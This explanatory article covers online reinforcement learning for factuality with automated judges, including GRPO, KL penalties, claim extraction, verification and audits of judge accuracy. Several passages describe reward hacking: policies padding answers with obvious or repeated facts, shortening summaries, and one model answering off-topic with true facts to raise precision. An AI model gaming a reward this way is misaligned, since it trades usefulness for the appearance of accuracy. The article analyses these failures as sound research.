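# Online reinforcement learning for factuality without human labels: the trade-offs of automated feedback

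## What does it mean to train a model for factuality online and without human labels?

Large language models state falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations, as fluently as they state facts. One way to reduce hallucinations is to train the model further with reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts at a task and a numerical reward determines which attempts the training algorithm encourages. For factuality, the attempts are written answers, and the reward reflects how well evidence supports them. The training is online if the model keeps writing new answers as it changes, and it needs no human labels if software grades all of them. Most of the method's difficulties arise because this software makes mistakes that the model can learn to exploit.

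### One training step

*Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2024) uses prompts such as "Write me a paragraph biography of Mary Wollstonecraft." Suppose an online training run draws this prompt. The model being trained, called the policy, responds with several biographies, called rollouts. It picks each next word at random according to its own probabilities, so the biographies differ, and some are more accurate than others.

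An automated judge now scores the rollouts. In a common design, it extracts the checkable claims from each biography, searches an encyclopedia or the web for relevant passages, and has a second language model, the verifier, mark each claim as supported or not. The simplest reward is the share of claims that are supported, called the answer's factual precision. If each of the four biographies contains ten claims, and the judge finds support for nine, seven, five and three, the rewards are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3.

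Something has to turn these four numbers into a change in the model's weights. The usual choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. GRPO grades on a curve. It gives each rollout an advantage, which measures how far the rollout's reward lies above or below the average for its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

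Here r is a rollout's reward and n is the number of rollouts for the prompt. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Tong Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula with eight rollouts per prompt. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Xilun Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses four and omits the division by the standard deviation. The table applies both versions to three groups of four rollouts.

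| Rewards in the group | Mean | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.6 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | +0.3, +0.1, −0.1, −0.3 |
| 0.63, 0.61, 0.59, 0.57 | 0.6 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | +0.03, +0.01, −0.01, −0.03 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

With division, a gap of six percentage points between the best and worst biographies pushes the model as hard as a gap of sixty. This is harmless if the judge is accurate to within a point or two. If its scores vary randomly by five points, much of the push in the middle row is noise. The version without division gives that noise only a tenth of the weight.

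The weight update then makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in above-average rollouts more probable and those in below-average rollouts less probable. A clipping rule limits how far one update goes. *DAPO* (2025), which describes large-scale training on mathematics, gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.01, which can rise to at most 0.012 at the usual setting of 0.2. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The three supported claims in the worst biography therefore lose probability along with the seven unsupported ones, and the single unsupported claim in the best biography gains probability. The algorithm has to separate supported claims from unsupported ones statistically, over many groups, because supported claims appear more often in good answers.

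Left to itself, this procedure would chase the reward wherever it led. Tian and colleagues describe the danger as overoptimization, in which a policy earns a high reward by exploiting quirks of the reward function. The standard precaution is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training then seeks the policy that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

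$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer to it, π is the policy, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before the training, and β is a coefficient that sets how strongly the training penalizes moving away from that copy. 𝔼 is an average over prompts and answers, and the second average is the KL divergence. For a single answer, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability now and its probability at the start. If each token in a 500-token answer has become 10% more probable, that logarithm is about 48. With a β of 0.001, the value that Tong Chen and colleagues chose for their larger model, the penalty is about 0.05, on a reward that runs from 0 to 1. The penalty is small for such an answer, but it grows as the policy moves further from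 the starting model.

*DAPO* drops the KL term, arguing that a model learning long chains of mathematical reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. But its reward is computed by comparing the model's answer with a known correct one, which leaves the policy less to exploit. When the reward comes from a fallible judge, there is more reason to keep the KL term, even though it discourages the model from moving far.

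In the third row of the table, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero for every rollout. The standard deviation is also zero, which leaves the formula with division undefined, and implementations set the advantage to zero by convention, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the part of the update that depends on the reward then vanishes, leaving only the KL term. The policy therefore learns nothing about facts from such a group, whether its four biographies are all flawless or all equally bad. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that the KL term dominated the update in training on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts.

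Ties waste computation, and they are much more common when a judge gives only 0 or 1 than when it gives fractional scores. *DAPO* discards tied prompts and samples new ones until the batch is full. In its mathematics runs, adding this step raised the score on a competition test from 42 to 50.

### Online and offline

In offline training, researchers collect and score the answers beforehand, then train on that fixed set. The most common offline method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Tian and colleagues had a model write ten biographies of each person in their dataset and scored them automatically. Every pair with unequal scores became a training example, giving up to 45 pairs per person.

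In this offline design, the training set also consists of the model's own outputs, but they are all generated before training begins. As the weights change, the policy's errors change too, and the fixed set contains no examples of the new ones. In online training, the judge scores the current policy's outputs, so the corrections apply to the errors it makes now. However, the judge has to run thousands of times inside the training loop, and a policy that happens to exploit a weakness in the judge can keep earning reward from it for the rest of the run. A fixed set of pairs may also contain the judge's mistakes, but training on it doesn't add new ones.

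### Three things called factuality

Factuality training aims at truth about the world, but a judge has no access to that and can only compare one text with another. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023), which set the pattern of splitting an answer into claims and checking each one, states explicitly that it tests whether a chosen source supports a claim rather than whether the claim is "globally true or false".

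Whether a source supports a claim doesn't always match whether the claim is true. Min and colleagues took 30 claims about little-known people that had no support in Wikipedia and searched for them across the whole web. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by the writer Hibo Wardere, which appeared in Google Books. A judge that checked only Wikipedia would have penalised a model for stating the title correctly. Wikipedia can also support a false claim. Its text credited the Indian film-maker Sajid Nadiadwala with several awards for one film, while a table in Wikipedia correctly listed only one. A judge that retrieved the text would count the false claim as supported. People can also disagree about whether a source supports a claim. When two of the project's fact-checkers labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on which system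 had written them. About 70% of the disagreements came from claims on which the source was open to more than one reading.

Judges also differ in what they count as failure. Tong Chen and colleagues set the reward to zero if the verifier finds a contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents. A claim that the documents don't address doesn't lower the reward, though it would count as unsupported in a precision score. They rightly call the result "a proxy for true factual correctness".

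Factuality also differs from consistency with a supplied document. When a user asks for a summary of a report, a consistency check compares the summary with the report. If the report misdates a treaty, a summary that repeats the wrong date is consistent, and one that silently corrects it is not. Tong Chen and colleagues use "intrinsic hallucination" for a conflict with the prompt or supplied text and "extrinsic hallucination" for claims that the model's training data does not support. They try to reduce only the extrinsic kind. A single reward can combine factuality and consistency. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) includes a "faithfulness" term in its reward, which measures the share of an answer's claims that agree with the model's own preceding reasoning. Because this term checks only consistency, a model could do well on it even if all its claims were wrong.

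### Why people leave the loop

Min and colleagues hired freelance fact-checkers at $15 to $25 an hour to check short biographies, which averaged about 110 to 155 words but each contained some 26 to 41 claims. From that work, Tian and colleagues estimate that checking a biography takes about nine minutes and that checking 505 of them costs about $2,000, which agrees with the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues report.

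Such prices are high but perhaps affordable for offline training. The biography experiment of Tian and colleagues used 288 people for training, with ten biographies each, and at $4 per biography, human checking would have cost about $11,500. Online training requires checking many more answers. Tong Chen and colleagues score eight rollouts for each of 16 prompts at every step, so a typical run of 2,000 steps produces 256,000 answers. At the same rates, human checking would cost about a million dollars and take 38,400 hours, or roughly 19 years of full-time work for one person. The labels would also be of little use for the next run, since a different policy writes different answers.

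Xilun Chen and colleagues' run was far smaller, with about 4,000 prompts and four rollouts each, so people could have checked its 16,000 answers for about $64,000. A large company can afford that, so delay is the harder obstacle, because the next update cannot start until the scores are in. Even with a fact-checker ready for every rollout, waiting nine minutes a step would add up to twelve and a half days over 2,000 steps. Chen and colleagues' automated judge takes under five seconds an answer on average, though it occupied 32 high-end graphics processors, as many as the training itself. They also cite the cost of human checking, $4 per response, as the reason their study has no human validation of its results.

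### What people still supply

"No human labels" means that nobody scores the rollouts. People still make most of the decisions that the scores depend on, including the choice of Wikipedia or Google Search as the standard of support. Tong Chen and colleagues go further and fix the evidence in advance. For each training prompt, they run a web search using a reference answer from their dataset, store up to ten pages, and discard the prompt if they find fewer than three. The reference answers come from logged conversations with OpenAI's models. The policy therefore trains only on questions that are well documented on the web, and its answers are checked against pages that another model's answer helped to select.

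The prompts also have human origins. Both groups draw on WildChat, a large collection of conversations between real users and chatbots. Tong Chen and colleagues used a language model to pick out the conversations with checkable content. Xilun Chen and colleagues tried a similar approach but found the selection noisy, so they had a model generate 7,000 new questions that imitated two sets of examples, one of them from WildChat. They also wrote two worked examples by hand to show the model how to reason carefully about facts.

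Labels may still be used to train the judge, even when the policy is trained without them. Tian and colleagues used a small language model already fine-tuned for fact-checking as their verifier. *OpenFC* (2026) trains a verifier by reinforcement learning on claims labelled with the correct verdict, and uses only claims that the verifier gets wrong at least once in three attempts. Researchers also evaluate judges by comparing them with human annotations, such as those Min and colleagues paid for.

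Question-answering datasets involve another kind of human work, the gold answer, which is a reference answer fixed before training begins. Training on gold answers is also automated, but it differs from training on a judge's verdicts. With gold answers, a rule compares the model's final answer with the reference and gives, for instance, 1 for a match and −1 otherwise. This is very reliable, but it needs questions with a single short answer. *DAPO* had a language model rewrite mathematics problems so that every solution was an integer, because the matching rule was unreliable on expressions with roots and fractions. A biography of Mary Wollstonecraft cannot be reduced to one answer in this way, since thousands of different biographies would be equally correct. A judge can assess long answers like this because it needs no reference and instead produces a new verdict for each rollout from the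 evidence it retrieves, but its errors depend on how the policy words things.

A training run can use human-written gold answers to decide when to stop, even if its reward involves no human labels. Tong Chen and colleagues halt training if the model's score falls by more than 10% on any of ten general benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of science questions whose answers human experts wrote.

### From preference pairs to online training

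Work on long answers began offline. Tian and colleagues showed in 2023 that DPO on automatically scored pairs could reduce factual errors, and Lin and colleagues also used DPO in their 2024 method, FLAME. One reason to stay offline was that scoring was slow. VeriScore, a 2024 judge that checks claims through web search, originally needed about two minutes per answer. Xilun Chen and colleagues cut this to the five seconds mentioned above by running its operations in parallel. In August 2025 they released what they describe as the first online recipe for long-form factuality, with a reward that can weigh detail and relevance alongside precision. Tong Chen and colleagues followed in October with their all-or-nothing reward. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses these two rewards as its reinforcement learning baselines, and *Think Through Uncertainty* applies GRPO to long answers, with a language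 model grading their relevance and the verifiability of each claim.

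## How does an automated judge turn an answer into a score, and how often is it right?

Most automated judges of long answers extract the claims and check each one, following FActScore, which Min and colleagues built to grade biographies. These judges can make mistakes at every step, from extracting the claims, before they have looked at any evidence, to giving the final verdict.

### Extracting the claims

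A sentence is too large a unit to grade. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore had a language model split each answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information.

The sentence "Mary Wollstonecraft, a Londoner who died in 1797, wrote *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, and everyone should read it" contains four statements: she came from London, she died in 1797, she wrote the book, and everyone should read the book. Evidence can settle the first three, but the fourth is an opinion. A judge that treats it as a factual claim will probably mark it unsupported and give the sentence a score of 0.75, although nothing in it is false. This rarely matters for biographies, which consist mostly of checkable statements,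 but it matters a good deal when a user asks which laptop to buy, because the answer is likely to include recommendations.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extended the method beyond biographies. It added a step that rewrites vague references, so that "she wrote it" becomes a claim that makes sense on its own. Another new step discards claims irrelevant to the question, and discarded claims can't count against the answer even if they are false. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports the objection that this step also discards many claims a judge could have verified.

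*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) raised that objection. Its judge, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state that a reliable outside source could confirm. This excludes opinions, advice, instructions, hypotheticals and personal experiences. VeriScore would drop the recommendation about Wollstonecraft's book and give the sentence 1.0. It processes the answer one sentence at a time, but its extraction model also receives the rest of the answer, so it can work out who "she" is without a separate rewriting step. Human evaluators found the claims it extracted more sensible than those from earlier methods across eight kinds of writing task. Excluding unverifiable statements also removes a bad incentive in training, because a policy graded on them could raise its score by cutting advice that the user had asked for.

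Extraction remains error-prone. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, describe an answer that listed unpredictable weather, which can bring sudden rainstorms, among the hazards of crossing a rainforest. VeriScore extracted the claim that "navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms", which the answer never made, and reasonably marked it unsupported. Amatya and colleagues found the opposite error in a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, where VeriScore extracted bare song titles as claims and counted them as supported. VeriScore also counts near-duplicates separately, so calling someone "a community leader" twice adds two supported claims. When Amatya and colleagues ran the scoring twice on the same answers, the two lists of claims were identical for fewer than half of the answers.

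### Finding evidence and reaching a verdict

FActScore retrieves passages from Wikipedia, while SAFE and VeriScore use Google Search. VeriScore submits each extracted claim as its own query. Judges need this evidence to score accurately. When Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT to verify claims from memory, it put the factual precision of biographies it had written at 90%, while human fact-checkers had put it at 58%. With retrieved passages, ChatGPT's estimate was 65%.

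The verification step itself is simple. In FActScore, the prompt contains the retrieved passages, the claim and the question "True or False?", and the verdict is whichever of the two words the model considers more probable. The score of an answer is then

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,a \text{ is supported by } C\,]$$

where A is the list of claims in answer y, |A| is their number, C is the source of evidence, and the bracket counts as 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. Every claim has the same weight, so a wrong year of death costs no more than a wrong favourite dish.

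The formula is undefined for an answer without claims, so researchers have to choose a score for it. Amatya and colleagues assign zero. One model they tested had learned to reply in about one word. On a set of general questions, its average precision was 0.10 with claimless answers scored as zero, and would have been 0.78 with those answers left out.

Min and colleagues report that their automated score comes within two percentage points of the human one. This figure is for the average over all the biographies that one system wrote, using the best of several versions of the judge, and the best version differed from system to system. An average can be accurate even when many verdicts are wrong, because a false claim accepted in one biography cancels a true claim rejected in another. In Min and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT was better than a smaller model at verifying individual claims, but most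 of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims. The smaller model, combined with a second statistical check, made more mistakes, but they roughly cancelled out, and it estimated the precision of ChatGPT's biographies at 58.7%, close to the human score of 58.3%.

The balanced judge is better for ranking chatbots. For training, a judge's accuracy on single claims and answers matters more than its accuracy on averages, because GRPO compares four or eight individual answers to one prompt, which leaves little room for errors to cancel.

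### Checking the whole answer at once

Tong Chen and colleagues use an all-or-nothing reward that needs no claim extraction. Their verifier takes the prompt, the complete answer and retrieved passages together as input. The score is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. To select the passages, they split the stored web pages into 512-token pieces, rank these with BM25, a standard formula based on shared words, and give the verifier the top eight.

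The two methods differ most on claims that the evidence doesn't address, which lower a precision score but pass the contradiction check. The table shows the result each method would give for three hypothetical answers of ten claims each, if neither method made mistakes.

| The ten claims in the answer | Claim-by-claim precision | Single-pass score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 supported, 2 not addressed | 0.8 | 1 |
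| 8 supported, 2 contradicted | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 supported, 8 not addressed | 0.2 | 1 |

The first two answers get the same precision, although only the second conflicts with the evidence. The single-pass score doesn't distinguish the first answer from the third, which is almost entirely unverified.

Which treatment is better depends on why the evidence neither supports nor contradicts a claim. Sometimes the search has missed a true fact, as with the memoir title that Min and colleagues found only in Google Books. At other times, the lack of any mention is a good sign that the claim is false. Min and colleagues also examined 30 unsupported claims from the search-based chatbot PerplexityAI. Thirteen each contradicted a single sentence in Wikipedia. Finding the errors in seven others required reading a whole page, often because the page omitted something it would have mentioned if it were true.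 One biography credited the actress Julia Faye with a role in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but her Wikipedia page doesn't mention the film and the film's page doesn't mention her. No passage contradicts the claim, so a contradiction check would probably pass it.

Long answers make the problem worse because the single-pass verifier is given eight passages regardless of the answer's length. For an answer with 23 claims, that is about one passage for every three claims, so there is a fair chance that none of the passages is relevant to an invented detail.

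A judge can combine the two approaches by extracting claims and giving credit for every claim that isn't contradicted. Tong Chen and colleagues also tested this version. A complete retrieval failure does no harm here, because if all the documents are irrelevant, every rollout gets the same full marks and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If claims must be supported to earn credit, a search that works for one rollout and fails for another creates a difference in reward unrelated to the answers.

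### The cost of a verdict

Rajendhran and colleagues counted the operations VeriScore needs to score one answer. An average answer of 14 sentences yields 23 claims, so the judge makes 14 calls to the extraction model, 23 web searches and 23 calls to the verifier. Run one after another, these 60 operations take about 100 seconds, and the searches take only about 21 of those.

The faster version that Xilun Chen and colleagues built keeps all of these steps but takes under five seconds. It sends all the sentences to the extraction model in one batch, runs the searches concurrently, and then verifies all the claims in another batch. The three stages still run in sequence, because the searches need the claims and the verifier needs the search results. The total computation is also much the same, which is why the judge needed eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.3, on 32 Nvidia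 H100 processors. The judge also needs many searches. The trained model made about 40 claims per answer on the study's benchmarks, so if the training answers were similar, a run with 16,000 rollouts would have needed some 640,000 searches.

A smaller model can take over most of the pipeline. VeriFastScore, proposed by Rajendhran and colleagues, is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the outputs of VeriScore. It uses each sentence of the answer as a search query, so it doesn't need to extract claims before searching. It then reads the answer together with all the search results, over 4,000 tokens on average, and lists the claims with a verdict on each. Rajendhran and colleagues report that it is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore overall, but their average times, about 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore, give a ratio closer to 4.5. The higher figure may be an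 average of the speedups on individual answers.

The shortcut loses some accuracy. With search results retrieved by sentence, VeriFastScore reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict, gave another 17.6% the opposite verdict, and missed 15%. On the claims that both judges extracted, they agreed about four times in five. Their scores had a correlation of 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for the averages of 12 language models. Neither correlation quite measures what matters for training, which is whether the judges agree on which of, say, four answers to the same prompt is best. Two judges' scores can correlate well across prompts simply because both are higher on easier prompts, even if the judges disagree about which answer to each prompt is best.

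All these comparisons treat VeriScore's output as correct, so they don't measure how often VeriFastScore judges the evidence correctly. Rajendhran and colleagues manually reviewed 401 claims and found none that VeriFastScore had made up, though it had missed claims in 29% of the answers. The task is hard even for much larger models. GPT-4o, given three worked examples, reached a correlation of only 0.33 with VeriScore and found no claims in 29% of the answers. Rajendhran and colleagues consider VeriFastScore poorly suited to training that needs rapid feedback, because it must write out the full list of claims each time.

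The single-pass check writes no such list. Tong Chen and colleagues report that it handles two to four times as many answers in a given time as a VeriScore reward, depending on answer length. They ran four copies of Qwen3-32B on eight H100 GPUs. Much of the speedup probably comes from reading less. In their VeriScore baseline, the verifier reads up to four 256-token passages per claim, or up to about 23,500 tokens for an answer with 23 claims. The single-pass verifier reads at most 4,096 tokens of evidence, once per answer.

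They also removed web search from the training loop. The judge instead retrieves passages from web pages that they had stored for each prompt with the help of a reference answer. This saves time, and the judge checks all rollouts for a prompt against the same pages. Rajendhran and colleagues note that with live search, Google can return both supporting and contradicting passages for the same claim, so the verdict may flip.

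The cached pages match the reference answer, so they may not cover what the policy says. Suppose the reference answer about Wollstonecraft and the cached pages both concentrate on her books. If a rollout invents an episode from her years in Paris, the cache may contain nothing that contradicts it, and the answer passes. A judge that required support would penalize a true statement about Paris if the pages didn't cover it. Tong Chen and colleagues concede that the cache may not hold all the relevant information, but they expect it to expose most incorrect answers. That seems likely for central facts, such as the dates of her books, and less likely for incidental ones. The cache may also cover less of what the policy says as training continues, because the policy's answers change while the pages stay the same.

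### An audit of 300 verdicts

Amatya and colleagues checked VeriScore's verdicts by hand on 300 claims from answers by six models, five of them trained for factuality. Two hundred of the claims came from biographies and the rest from answers to general questions. They balanced the sample so that VeriScore had accepted about half the claims.

Two of the authors then labelled the claims independently, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. For each claim, they saw the prompt, the surrounding sentences and up to ten web search results. They decided from this evidence alone whether it supported the claim, failed to support it, or left the matter open. For the comparison, they counted open cases as unsupported, as the judge does. Both annotators thought that 24 of the 300 items were not claims.

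VeriScore agreed with the annotators' consensus on 84% of the claims, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The two annotators both labelled 261 claims and agreed on 203 of them (78%), with a kappa of 0.50. The consensus covers only those 203 claims, so the 84% figure excludes the claims on which the annotators disagreed. VeriScore agreed with one annotator 80% of the time and with the other 75% of the time.

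VeriScore wrongly rejected claims far more often than it wrongly accepted them. Among the consensus claims, it was right on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Together with the overall agreement rate, these percentages imply that it accepted about 120 of the 203 claims, about four of them wrongly, and rejected about 80, about 28 of them wrongly. Amatya and colleagues conclude that VeriScore's precision is, if anything, an underestimate.

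The audit tested whether the judge reads its evidence correctly, not whether its verdicts are true. It counted a rejection as wrong only if both annotators saw support for the claim in the search results. If the results didn't support a true claim, the annotators were supposed to reject it too, and the audit then counted the judge as correct. VeriScore therefore probably rejects a larger share of true claims than the audit suggests. The amount of evidence found also depends heavily on which sources are searched. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article, the article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

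We can infer little about the single-pass check from these figures, because it uses a different model and a different question. Its typical mistake may well be the opposite one, accepting too much.

### What the judge's mistakes teach the policy

The audit's error rates make it possible to estimate how far a score might be off. Suppose VeriScore accepts six of the ten claims in a biography, so that the measured precision is 0.60. At the audit's rates, 97% of the six accepted claims and 35% of the four rejected ones would really have support:

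$$6 \times 0.97 + 4 \times 0.35 = 5.82 + 1.40 = 7.22$$

The expected true precision is about 0.72, where "true" means what careful readers would find in the same evidence. This estimate is an illustration and shouldn't be used as a correction formula. The 65% comes from only about 80 claims, so sampling error alone could move it by ten points either way and put the estimate between 0.68 and 0.76. The sample also contained a larger share of irrelevant claims than ordinary answers do, because Amatya and colleagues balanced it for relevance as well.

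The judge's errors matter in GRPO because they vary from answer to answer. If every score were too low by the same amount, subtracting the group's average would cancel the error. In the example, the judge rejects about 19% of the claims that have support (1.40 out of 7.22). If these errors are random, a flawless ten-claim biography scores 0.81 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. Two flawless biographies of the same person would typically score about 0.14 apart, and training would push the policy towards one and away from the other even though both are equally accurate. This noise averages out over many prompts, but it slows learning.

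The share of rejections that are wrong also grows as the policy improves. If training raised the share of claims that are actually supported from 72% to 90%, and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge would reject about 2.7 claims per biography, of which 1.7 would be supported. Almost two thirds of its rejections would be wrong, compared with about a third before, because there would be far fewer unsupported claims.

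Longer training doesn't average out errors that favour one kind of claim over another. Obscure facts are probably the ones most often wrongly rejected. The audit doesn't report whether the wrongly rejected claims were obscure, but a little-known fact appears on fewer pages, so a search is more likely to miss it, and a verifier can more easily overlook a passing mention. Suppose one rollout states six famous facts about Wollstonecraft and the judge accepts them all. Another states the same six and adds four true details from her letters, of which the judge accepts one. The first scores 1.0 and the second 0.7. If this happens regularly, the policy learns to leave out details of that kind. A true detail that the judge rejects lowers the score as much as an invented one, so the reward gives the policy no sign that the detail was true.

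Avoiding obscure subjects is partly sound, because language models do make more mistakes about them. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training data to 16% for the rarest. A policy that avoids such material will therefore usually improve its actual accuracy as well as its score. But the judge's score doesn't help the policy separate obscure facts it learned in training from guesses, and the simplest response is to drop both. Under a judge that penalized only contradicted claims, the policy could keep the true details from the letters without penalty, but it could also keep any invented details that no retrieved passage happened to contradict.

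## What happens when the reward counts only correct facts?

A reward based only on correctness doesn't distinguish between an answer that avoids errors by getting its facts right and one that avoids them by stating very few facts. It also doesn't measure whether the facts are relevant to the question. Loss of detail had already appeared in 2023 in training on news summaries.

### One-sentence summaries

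Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained models to summarise BBC articles in one sentence. They used the XSum dataset, which treats each article's opening sentence as the reference summary and the rest as the text to summarise. Opening sentences often contain details that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, and earlier research had found that the remaining text supports only about 20% of the references. A model trained to imitate these references learns to add unsupported details.

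Roit and colleagues used online training to continue from an imitation-trained model. The reward came from a textual entailment classifier, which estimates whether one text follows from another. It reads the article and the whole summary, and the reward is the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to "entailed". A summary with a probability of 0.9 gets a reward of about −0.1, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets about −2.3. The reward requires no reference summary and measures only consistency with the article. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the imitation-trained model. One version used a penalty weight of 0.1, and the other used 0.2 and also sampled less randomly.

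The table compares the largest models, which had 11 billion parameters. The human ratings cover 100 articles, with three raters for each summary.

| Measure | Imitation only | Stronger KL penalty | Weaker KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: summary is entailed | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Raters: article supports everything | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Raters: summary captures the main idea | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
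| Raters: only necessary details | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Share of summary words found in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |

The raters were much stricter than the classifier but found nearly the same improvement. With the weaker penalty, the classifier's figure rose by 31 percentage points and the raters' by 29. The gain in consistency was therefore real, although more than 40% of the summaries still contained something the article didn't support.

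The summaries also became 18% shorter. Roit and colleagues inspected 60 summaries that changed during training in the run with the stronger penalty and for which the classifier's decision flipped, usually to "entailed". In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail, such as the suspected offence for which two people were arrested. In 13, it had replaced a specific detail with a broader one, such as saying that two astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". Both changes make a summary less likely to be wrong but also less informative.

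Roit and colleagues also expected that the policy might copy sentences from the article, which guarantees entailment, but it copied very little. Their measure of copying, which roughly tracks the average length of copied passages, rose from 0.79 to 0.98, while two earlier methods for producing consistent summaries scored 1.21 and 1.42.

It's debatable whether the shorter summaries were worse. Raters thought they captured the main idea more often and contained fewer unnecessary details. But none of the four rating questions covered missing secondary details, and the one about conciseness favours leaving things out. Overlap with the reference summaries fell, but this is weak evidence of a loss because raters found only 23.6% of the references fully supported. Dropping a detail that might be wrong often improves a one-sentence summary, but someone who asks for a biography usually wants the details.

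The damage was clearer in the smallest model (220 million parameters), whose summaries shrank to about half the length of the references under the settings that worked for the largest model. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger starting model gives uninformative summaries a lower probability, so the KL penalty does more to discourage them. The damage was also small where there were few errors to remove. On summaries of Reddit posts, reinforcement learning raised the share that the classifier accepted from 94% to 99%, and the average length fell by only about one token.

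Some errors survived training because the classifier missed them, so the reward didn't penalize them. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. O'Malley had been an ambassador, and Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier accepted such additions because it relied on what it had learned in its own training as well as on the article.

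### True statements about something else

The entailment classifier is supposed to reject any claim that the article doesn't support, even a true one. But when the evidence is the whole web, nearly any true claim counts as supported, even if it's irrelevant to the question.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how much obvious or repeated statements can inflate factual precision. They point out that a biography of Joe Biden could score 100% by repeating ten times that he is a human. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to fill biographies with obvious facts, and its FActScore precision rose from 54.0% to 83.0%. A version trained to repeat itself reached 78.0%. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% with obvious facts, so the score barely reflected how much a model knew.

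One remedy is to filter the claims before verifying them. The filter discards any claim that another claim implies, and gives little weight to claims that would be true of almost anybody. It lowered the scores of the Mistral model's padded biographies from 83.0% to 36.2% and those of GPT-2's from 82.2% to under 1%, while ordinary biographies lost only about four points.

Jiang and colleagues deliberately trained their models to pad, but Xilun Chen and colleagues saw similar behavior emerge during early experiments with online training. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then offered information about immigration law instead and gave a long list of correct facts. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail but contained almost nothing about Wildes. A filter for obvious or repeated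 claims would probably pass most of these facts, because they are neither. Catching such an answer requires a relevance check, which Jiang and colleagues offer as an option.

### A reward with three parts

Xilun Chen and colleagues responded with a reward that adds up precision, detail and relevance:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{answer beats the reference answer}]$$

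F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and λ and μ set the weights of the second and third terms. The policy writes out its reasoning before answering, and the judge ignores this reasoning. If the policy does not separate the reasoning from the answer in the required format, the reward is −1.

The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator. It discourages invented claims, and the added 1 prevents division by zero when an answer has no claims. Amatya and colleagues point out that the added 1 also favours longer answers when precision is equal. One correct claim out of one earns 0.50, ten out of ten earn 0.91, and fifty out of fifty earn 0.98. The term therefore removes most of the benefit of giving only one safe fact, but it does little to distinguish a moderately short answer from a long one.

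The second term is meant to discourage answers with little detail. It counts supported claims instead of words, because a policy could make an answer longer by inventing things. The logarithm makes each additional claim worth less than the previous one. With λ at 0.01, going from 10 supported claims to 20 adds about 0.006 to the reward, and going from 40 to 50 adds about 0.002.

The third term targets off-topic answers. The judge is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that the training started from. It writes its own answer to the question, then decides whether that answer or the policy's is better. The term equals μ if the policy's answer wins and zero otherwise. The judge is told to compare overall quality, ignore length, and not verify any facts. Its verdict therefore depends on more than relevance, and an off-topic answer can still win if the starting model's answer is worse.

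The first term also determines when an additional claim is worth including. If p is the probability that the judge will mark the claim as supported, then

$$\frac{F+p}{T+2} > \frac{F}{T+1} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad p > \frac{F}{T+1}$$

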